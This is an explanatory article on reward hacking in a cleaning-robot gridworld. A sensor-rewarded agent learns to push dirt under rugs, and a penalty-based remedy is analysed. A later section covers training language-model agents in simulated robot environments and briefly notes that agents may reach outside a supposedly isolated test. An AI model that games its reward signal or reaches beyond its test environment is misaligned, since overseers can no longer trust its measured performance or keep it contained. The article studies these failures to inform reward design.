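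Osei trained two agents on one fixed layout. The first learned from changes in the sensor score, with potential-based shaping to help it find the dirt. The second also received a penalty of 2 each time it covered a patch, and another 2 if the episode ended while it was carrying dirt.

| Agent | Rise in sensor score | Patches delivered | Penalised events | Patches covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
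| With penalties | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In each row, the rise in the sensor score equals the deliveries plus the penalised events. Osei proves that this always holds here, because any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot. The penalised events therefore measure the reward error exactly, even though the agent never receives the true reward. If a designer capped these events at K per episode, the number of deliveries would be at most K below the rise in the sensor score. Osei's agent had a fixed penalty instead of a cap, so this guarantee has not been tested in training.

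The paper contains two slips. It gives both agents a final sensor score of 23, but the first agent's score started at 20 and rose by 2, so it should be 22. It also describes the second agent as free of abandoned dirt, but that agent had one penalised event and no covering, so the robot was still holding a patch at the end.

The penalties may not explain all of the improvement. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and recorded runs of an honest robot made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version of the method, new experience eventually overwrote these recordings, and the agent's true score fell back towards the first agent's. The recordings seem to have been essential, because a random sequence of actions rarely ends in a delivery.

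Both agents trained and ran on the same layout with the same transitions, so the first failed because of its reward, not because of a mistaken model. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test whether the remedy works on a new layout. The remedy also requires the designer to list every way of fooling the sensor. This gridworld has only two, but a household robot could push dirt under a sofa or block the sensor, and the designer might leave both off the list.

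### Language-model agents

Developers also train language models to act in artificial environments, where a program checks whether each attempt succeeds. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) applies this to a model that controls a simulated robot. On three groups of tasks, the model's success rate rose from about 2% to about 70% in 148 training steps. On a fourth group, not yet included in the training, it rose from 0.4% to 39%. The paper also reports transfer to a new robot and to the real world.

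A check for completed tasks is easy to reuse because success means much the same in every group, whereas a reward for intermediate steps might suit only the tasks it was written for. The trained behaviour carried over less completely than the check, but the fourth group also has longer tasks, so the difference between 70% and 39% reflects both imperfect transfer and greater difficulty.

The designer of an artificial environment also has to know what the agents can reach from inside it. If agents in a supposedly isolated test can reach outside systems, the designer's model of the test leaves out part of the environment.
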